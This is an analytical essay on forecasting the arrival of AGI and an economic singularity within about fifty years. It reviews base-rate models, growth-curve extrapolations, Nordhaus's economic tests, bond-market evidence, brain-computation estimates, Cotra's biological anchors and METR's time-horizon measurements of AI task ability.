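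With X at 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so decades of unfulfilled promises about AI are weak evidence against it. Someone who puts the chance close to zero must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries. The starting year matters little for the same reason. Counting from 2000, when computers with roughly the brain's processing power first became affordable, raises the 12% in the table to 13% and the 23% to 29%.

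A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson tried two others. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research effort in general, so trials were accumulating unusually fast. This version doubled his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. Under these assumptions, his estimate for 2036 was 15%.

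His final figures combine the three versions and give an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. They put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%). Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the figure for 2060 as about 13%.

Several more years have passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that if it had not arrived by 2025, his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The same correction lowers his later estimates to about 10% by 2060 and 17% by 2100, which implies around 13% by the end of 2076.

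That figure takes no account of how close current systems are to AGI. The calculation records only whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI learns to write working software counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing improves. Davidson designed it this way to give people a starting point before they added other evidence, and he conceded that some would consider the excluded evidence most important. In 2021 he expected that evidence to lower the near-term chances, since the best systems were far from AGI. In 2026, AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, so the same kind of evidence now raises the chances.

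Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, concluded that forecasts of AI this century don't face an enormous burden of proof. The arithmetic supports him, since moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2076 as if it isn't. Although that is strong evidence, people often update by that much on ordinary matters.

### Extrapolating population and output

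Records of population and economic output go back further than those of AI research, and for most of history both grew faster as they got bigger. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted their 1960 curve to 24 estimates of world population. On a curve of this type, each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) lists the doubling times the curve implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

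The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population down. But the extrapolation failed even with its margin of error, because the population will not explode by 2032.

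According to Shendruk, the curve stayed close to the real population until the 1990s. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In the process behind the curve, more people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. That process broke down once families grew richer and had fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra people. The curve still matched the size of the population for about 25 years afterwards. This shows that a curve can fit past levels well even after the process behind it has stopped working.

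In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead described two million years of world output as a sequence of exponential "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output by a few hundred. If the pattern continues, the next mode will double the world economy in days, and Hanson saw weak evidence in the figures that it could begin within a century. In data Roodman later compiled, output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019 and was doubling roughly every twenty years. At that pace, it would reach two or three hundred times its 1820 level between about 2040 and 2050. But this forecast rests on only two past transitions, and a third is not guaranteed.

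Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve to the history of world output. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, when it rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. In his model, the growth rate increases in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5.

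Roodman's main innovation was to build in randomness. Earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. His model adds a random shock at every instant, and each shock affects everything afterwards. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He ran the model forward many times from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In one of them the economy explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE.

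Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible rather than certain, but it remained almost certain. Starting from the actual economy of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, which is not credible. The 95% range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

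Roodman's own checks suggest that his growth model is flawed. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only and compared its predictions with what happened next. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were correct, the high and low results would be scattered through time instead of grouped together.

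Growth since 2019 has continued to fall short of Roodman's model. His best-fitting curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and implies that output in 2026 would be about 70% above its 2019 level. That would have required growth of nearly 8% a year, but the world economy has grown at closer to 3%. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of this work, one commenter argues that slow periods tend to persist and that allowing for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. A delay of 20 to 40 years would move the median to between 2067 and 2087, and the fifty-year window ends within that range.

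Curves of this kind also fail for a more basic reason, which is that they require every important input, including labour and technology, to grow with output. In the standard growth models of the mid-twentieth century, labour and technology grow at fixed rates, which produces steady growth. Roodman showed that if they instead depend on output, as capital does, steady growth essentially disappears and the economy either explodes or collapses. Since the 1960s the real economy has been somewhere between these two sets of assumptions, because money still buys research but no longer leads to larger families and therefore more researchers. Innovations also take time to spread, so output cannot actually become infinite. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a crash.

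AI could restore this feedback loop, because a company can use its income to buy more artificial workers much faster than a society can raise children. Karnofsky therefore suggests that the last two centuries of fairly steady growth may be a "blip". Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* examines this mechanism and finds explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Its reasons for doubt include diminishing returns to research, a few tasks that are hard to automate, and the fact that the world economy has never grown by 30% in a year.

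Roodman also names AI as the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, so his 2047 date is not independent evidence about when AI will arrive. Without machines that can replace researchers, there is little reason to expect growth to return to its old curve. But growth has accelerated enormously at least twice in history, which weakens the argument that there will be no singularity because growth has always been steady and always will be.

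### Nordhaus's tests

If a singularity were approaching gradually, economic statistics should show early signs of it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, fast enough to double the economy in under four years. He thought it depended on whether "information capital", such as computers and software, could readily replace labour and other inputs. People still need physical goods such as food, so if information only complements physical inputs, even huge improvements in computers eventually stop affecting growth.

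In Nordhaus's example, labour stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, which makes them fairly good substitutes. Capital gradually comes to dominate production, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
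|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1; probably higher for information capital, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | The share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
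| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | The share rose, thanks mainly to software and other intellectual property; the share of computers fell | Positive, but over a century away |
| Official figures miss rapid gains from information technology | Industries that use the technology showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

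"Productivity" here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. The two distant dates come from extending trends in a straight line until they reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's example. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and published a final version of the paper in 2021. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the narrower point that the data contradicted four of the six predictions of the model in an early draft.

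American growth figures for 2026 look stronger. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Investment in AI was one cause. But that is one quarter's rate, and even if it continued, the economy would take more than sixteen years to double. Building data centres also adds to output whether or not the AI they run makes other industries more productive.

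Productivity is the better test, and it shows no break from its long-run trend. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is close to the American average since the Second World War and at the low end of its range over the past two years. This measure usually grows faster than the one Nordhaus used, because it also rises when workers get more equipment.

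Labour's share of income has moved in the direction that Nordhaus's model predicts. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If the remaining 50.4% counts as capital's share and keeps rising at the rate Nordhaus found, it will reach 80% around 2089. That date is very rough, because the 50.4% also includes income that is not a return to capital, such as part of what self-employed people earn. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and Nordhaus said that nobody understood the earlier decline well.

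The tests are good evidence that no singularity of Nordhaus's kind was under way by 2015, and the newer figures suggest that none is under way now. The tests are weaker evidence about 2050. In his model, change builds up slowly through investment, so signs of it would appear in the statistics decades ahead. But an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies could begin while national productivity still looked ordinary, particularly if other businesses adopt new technology slowly. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* said that economic arguments of this kind alone would probably put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but thought the methods relied on rather short-term data and strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

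### What bond markets imply

Unlike historical statistics, interest rates depend on what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected transformative AI within about thirty years, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they were. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer later or expect AI to kill them. Either belief reduces the supply of money to lend and raises the rate that borrowers must pay.

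In its simplest form the argument uses a standard equation:

r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, r is 3%. If everyone confidently expected growth of 30%, the interest rate would be 31%.

Few investors would be so confident, and a mere chance of transformation would raise interest rates much less. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that within thirty years they will be either dead or so rich that money hardly matters. A thirty-year bond is then worth 20% less to them, because there is only an 80% chance that its payment will be useful. To make up for this, the bond must pay about 0.75 percentage points more interest a year. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 points. So investors who would otherwise accept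 2% should demand about 2.7% in the first case and 4.3% in the second.

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% above inflation in 2025, up from near or below zero in 2021. The rise fits the argument, but government borrowing and central bank policy also affect these rates, and similar yields were normal in the mid-2000s. Rates at this level are hard to reconcile with investors thinking transformation within thirty years is more likely than not, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 10% or 20% chance.

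Critics also question the link between growth and saving. If AI enriches mainly the owners of capital, workers who fear for their wages may save more, which pushes rates down. Others doubt that investors have considered the matter at all. An investor who bets on higher rates may have to wait many years to be proved right, and she would collect her winnings just when money had become least useful. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that she need not wait for the AI itself, since she profits as soon as other investors change their minds. That is a fair reply if they change their minds soon, but she has no reason to bet now if she expects them to stay sceptical until the last few years before the AI arrives. Even the longest of these bonds mature after thirty years, so their prices carry almost no information about the last two decades before 2076.

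## Estimates from computing power and the brain

Since the 1970s, some forecasters have used the brain to estimate how powerful a computer must be to think as well as a person, a figure that growth curves and interest rates don't provide. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, project when people will be able to afford a machine that does as much, and take the result as a rough date for human-level AI.

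### Matching the brain's speed

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because engineers had already programmed computers to do similar work. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs about a billion (10⁹) instructions a second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

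Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue's computing power was equivalent to about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply the same fraction of his brainpower to the game. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴. But Moravec doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. Performance was doubling about every year, and he predicted that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

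Moravec revised his brain estimate twice, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he put it at 10¹² operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴. His date for cheap hardware that could match the brain still stayed near 2030, because computers were improving faster than he had expected. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only five years.

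In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom got a higher figure, roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. He treated this as an upper limit and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one. Top supercomputer speeds would have to double six times from the December 1997 record to reach the lower limit and sixteen times to reach the upper one. If they doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024.

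Computers reached the predicted power on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower limit by October 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the upper one in 2018, but human-level AI did not arrive with either. Bostrom had guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough to supply the software. In a note added in 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program to match human intelligence, and finding that program may take far more computation than running it.

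### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell its conversation from a person's, and he expects the singularity in 2045. In 2005 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. According to a timeline of his predictions in Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2020. He thought rapidly improving brain scans would supply the software by the end of the 2020s.

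AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got 2045. He projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. With the world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as much as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times more, which Kurzweil considered a deep enough change to count as the singularity. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason for choosing a billion. If machines with as much computing power as all of humanity arrive every year in the 2030s, the upheaval might well come then.

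The derivation also requires hardware to improve much faster than it has. A billionfold gain between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s means a doubling every five or six months. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. He told Science Friday that the latest machine on his chart did 135 billion calculations a second per dollar. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second in the mid-2070s, three decades later than he assumed.

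His hardware forecast for 2029 looks better. In the same interview he tied that date to about a trillion calculations a second, which his chart should reach a little before then at the recent pace. But he has lowered his brain estimate to 10¹⁴, and the software has come from machine learning instead of brain scans.

### How uncertain the brain estimate is

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. His central range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

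The range is wide because it comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, far less often than Bostrom assumed. Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal, but if it takes between 1 and 100, the total is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Having to model the detailed chemistry inside cells could raise the total, while shortcuts that replace whole groups of neurons, like those in Moravec's vision programs, could lower it. The figure of 10²¹ is based on the brain's power use, about 20 watts, and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information.

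### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shifted attention from the computing power needed to run a mind to that needed to train one. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and pictured a single system that could make the economy grow ten times faster. That is a higher bar than AGI and closer to the singularity.

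She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Since nobody could know the amount, she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
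| Genome | The brain's speed and the genome's size, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

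The remaining 10% went to the possibility that training takes more computation than any of the anchors suggests.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, because AI systems learn far less efficiently than children and start without the instincts that evolution gave us. She then ruled out the lowest values, arguing that if a training run that companies could easily afford in 2020 had been enough, some company would probably have done it already. That raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

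For the neural-network anchors, which carried most of the weight, she used the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training samples it needs, based on a pattern estimated from earlier systems. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

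For the medium horizon, F is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ lessons. Each takes about 32,000 seconds, or almost nine hours, so the total is

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra let each factor vary over a wide range, and her median was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. The horizon matters most, since lengthening it from half a minute to a year multiplies the requirement by a million. She thought a long horizon might be necessary because a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations that each lasted months or years.

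She then projected when anyone could afford that much computation. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. Spending on a single training run would rise quickly until it reached about 1% of the largest national economy, and then grow only as fast as that economy. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon requirement was a hundred billion times larger. Under her assumptions, effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year at first. At that rate it would reach the medium-horizon requirement in 2040, but slower growth in spending pushes the date later.

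Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She rounded her own median for transformative AI to 2050.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040, according to a comparison of forecasts by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. In her update, she explained that she was now using a lower threshold, AI that could automate research and development, particularly in AI itself. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short-horizon training look more promising. She had also begun to allow for early AI products attracting money and speeding up research, and deep learning had kept improving without hitting an obvious obstacle.

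### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he did not trust the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make calculations based on the old ones worthless. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra never made about how transformative AI would be built. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific complaints but still finds the estimates useful for setting rough limits. A better way of building AI would only bring the date forward, which answers Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but not someone who thinks that no amount of training of the present kind will produce the missing abilities.

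Almost every step also requires judgement. Cotra calls the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor somewhat arbitrary, and she thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible. Roodman, who reviewed a draft, disliked treating the anchors as rivals. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* recounts that he preferred a single model with two levels of training. One level trains a particular network, much as an animal learns during its life, and the other searches for a good design, much as evolution does. A commenter replied that the anchors are different guesses about what the first transformative system will look like, so it makes sense to give each a probability. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the result.

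The evolution anchor is the least secure. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total leaves out the animals' environment, and simulating a rich enough one could take many orders of magnitude more computation. On the other hand, engineers could use smaller populations and clearer measures of success than evolution did. Cotra knew of considerations on both sides and did not adjust the figure. It is a very rough guide to how much computation a brute-force search might need, and the true amount could be higher.

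### The forecast after six years

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a review by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had projected 3.6-fold. She came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error, responsible for roughly three-quarters of the gap, was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient every year rather than the 1.3 times she had projected.

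She had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main evidence was a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress on the hardest tasks was much faster.

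Raw computation also exceeded Cotra's forecast, though by less. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run of mid-2025 would use around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but if raw computation kept growing at the 3.6-fold yearly rate in Crox's review, the largest runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. If better algorithms are counted as well, effective compute would be around 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2026, over a thousand times what her rate implies.

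When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's 2023 model, a later one of the same type, its date for AGI moved to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test these models. Cotra's distribution gave dates this early less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that her distribution was too confident because it used fixed values for the improvement in algorithms and the fall in prices instead of ranges.

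Her broader assumptions held up well. AI has improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected. Effective compute in 2026 is about a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median requirement, but the economy is not growing ten times faster, so that anchor now deserves less weight than the 5% she gave it.

The evidence on horizons is harder to interpret. Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest horizons ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day, but this is evidence about the length of tasks a model can do after training. Cotra listed several ways a model might learn from short exercises and still manage long tasks. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word now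 do hours of work, which if anything favours the anchors that require less computing power.

### The fifty-year window

If the framework is right, most of the anchors' requirements would be met well within fifty years. Starting from 10³⁰ in 2026, effective compute must grow by 23% a year to reach the medium-horizon requirement by the end of 2076, 45% to reach the long-horizon requirement and 66% to reach the evolution requirement. Growth has recently been close to 1,000% a year, though limits on chips, power and money will keep that from lasting long. Even if raw computation stopped growing and algorithms improved by only 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed, effective compute would reach about 5 × 10³⁵ by 2076, above the median requirement for four of the six anchors. But algorithms might not improve that fast, since researchers have relied on growing computing power to find better ones.

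Cotra's original distribution gave 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which suggests roughly two-thirds by 2076. The result depends heavily on growth. Hadshar and her colleagues kept the same anchors but used slower growth forecasts, made in 2022 by people with strong forecasting records, and got only about 35% by 2070. Actual growth has been faster than in either version, so someone who accepts the framework should now go above two-thirds. Cotra also expected her calculation to understate the probability for dates around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. However, the 10% she set aside for the possibility that the requirements exceed every anchor still applies.

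The larger doubt is whether enough computation will produce the abilities at all, and the next few years should test this. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent pace, it will pass the short-horizon requirement in 2027 and the medium-horizon one around 2031. If the economy and the pace of research still look ordinary several years after that, the hardware will exist without the AI that Cotra's framework predicted, as happened with Bostrom's framework after 2018.

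## Measured trends in what AI models can do

Cotra's framework assumes that enough computation will produce the abilities that matter. Other researchers measure those abilities directly, and many of the forecasts with the earliest dates extend the trends they find.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long human experts take, that it completes at a stated success rate. (It is unrelated to the training horizon in Cotra's anchors.)

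METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes at one hour and four hours average to two hours. Each model tries every task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating.

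A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on two-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 32-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Its 99% horizon is less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take a great many very short tasks to measure, but it has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons.

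An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's experts, who start each task with little background, much like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knows the project would often need less time, so the human standard is lower than it sounds.

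### From minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was still seven months for the whole period, but it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

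*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

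| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
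| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not given in Faisal's report |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but the result convinced her that her January forecast was too low. The interval is so wide because the tests were nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task in a set, its success rate never drops to 50% within the range of the data, so METR has to extrapolate to find where it would. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

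The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. This will be hard to fix, because timing three experts on one month-long task takes three months of skilled labour, and the labour required doubles whenever the horizon does.

Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than the trend. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace. A bias that changes with task length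 would make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found one possible reason. On METR's tasks, the difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time a human needs goes from 2 minutes to 30, and then rises steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

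The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which explains some of their fast progress in that period. But the pace has held up since. The longest time horizon rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to a 40-hour working week in November 2026. That is 4.3 doublings in 19 months, or one about every four and a half months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

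### Extending the line

A working week is about 40 hours, a working month 167 and a working year 2,000. Starting from a week, the horizon must double log₂(167/40) = 2.1 times to reach a month and log₂(2,000/40) = 5.6 times to reach a year. The dates below count from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a month | Horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the latest estimate) | July 2027 | July 2028 |
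| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 12 months | December 2028 | July 2032 |
| 3 years | January 2033 | October 2043 |

The doubling time matters a lot for planning for 2030, but much less for the fifty-year question. A year-long horizon would arrive after 2076 only if the doubling time averaged almost nine years, fifteen times the doubling time of the slow trend in METR's original data. An error in the starting point matters even less. If the true horizon today were four hours instead of forty, the dates in the top row would be one year later.

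Progress could still slow. Some of the speed since 2024 probably came from reinforcement learning, which could grow very fast because it started with a small share of computation. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computation. METR sees no slowing so far but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

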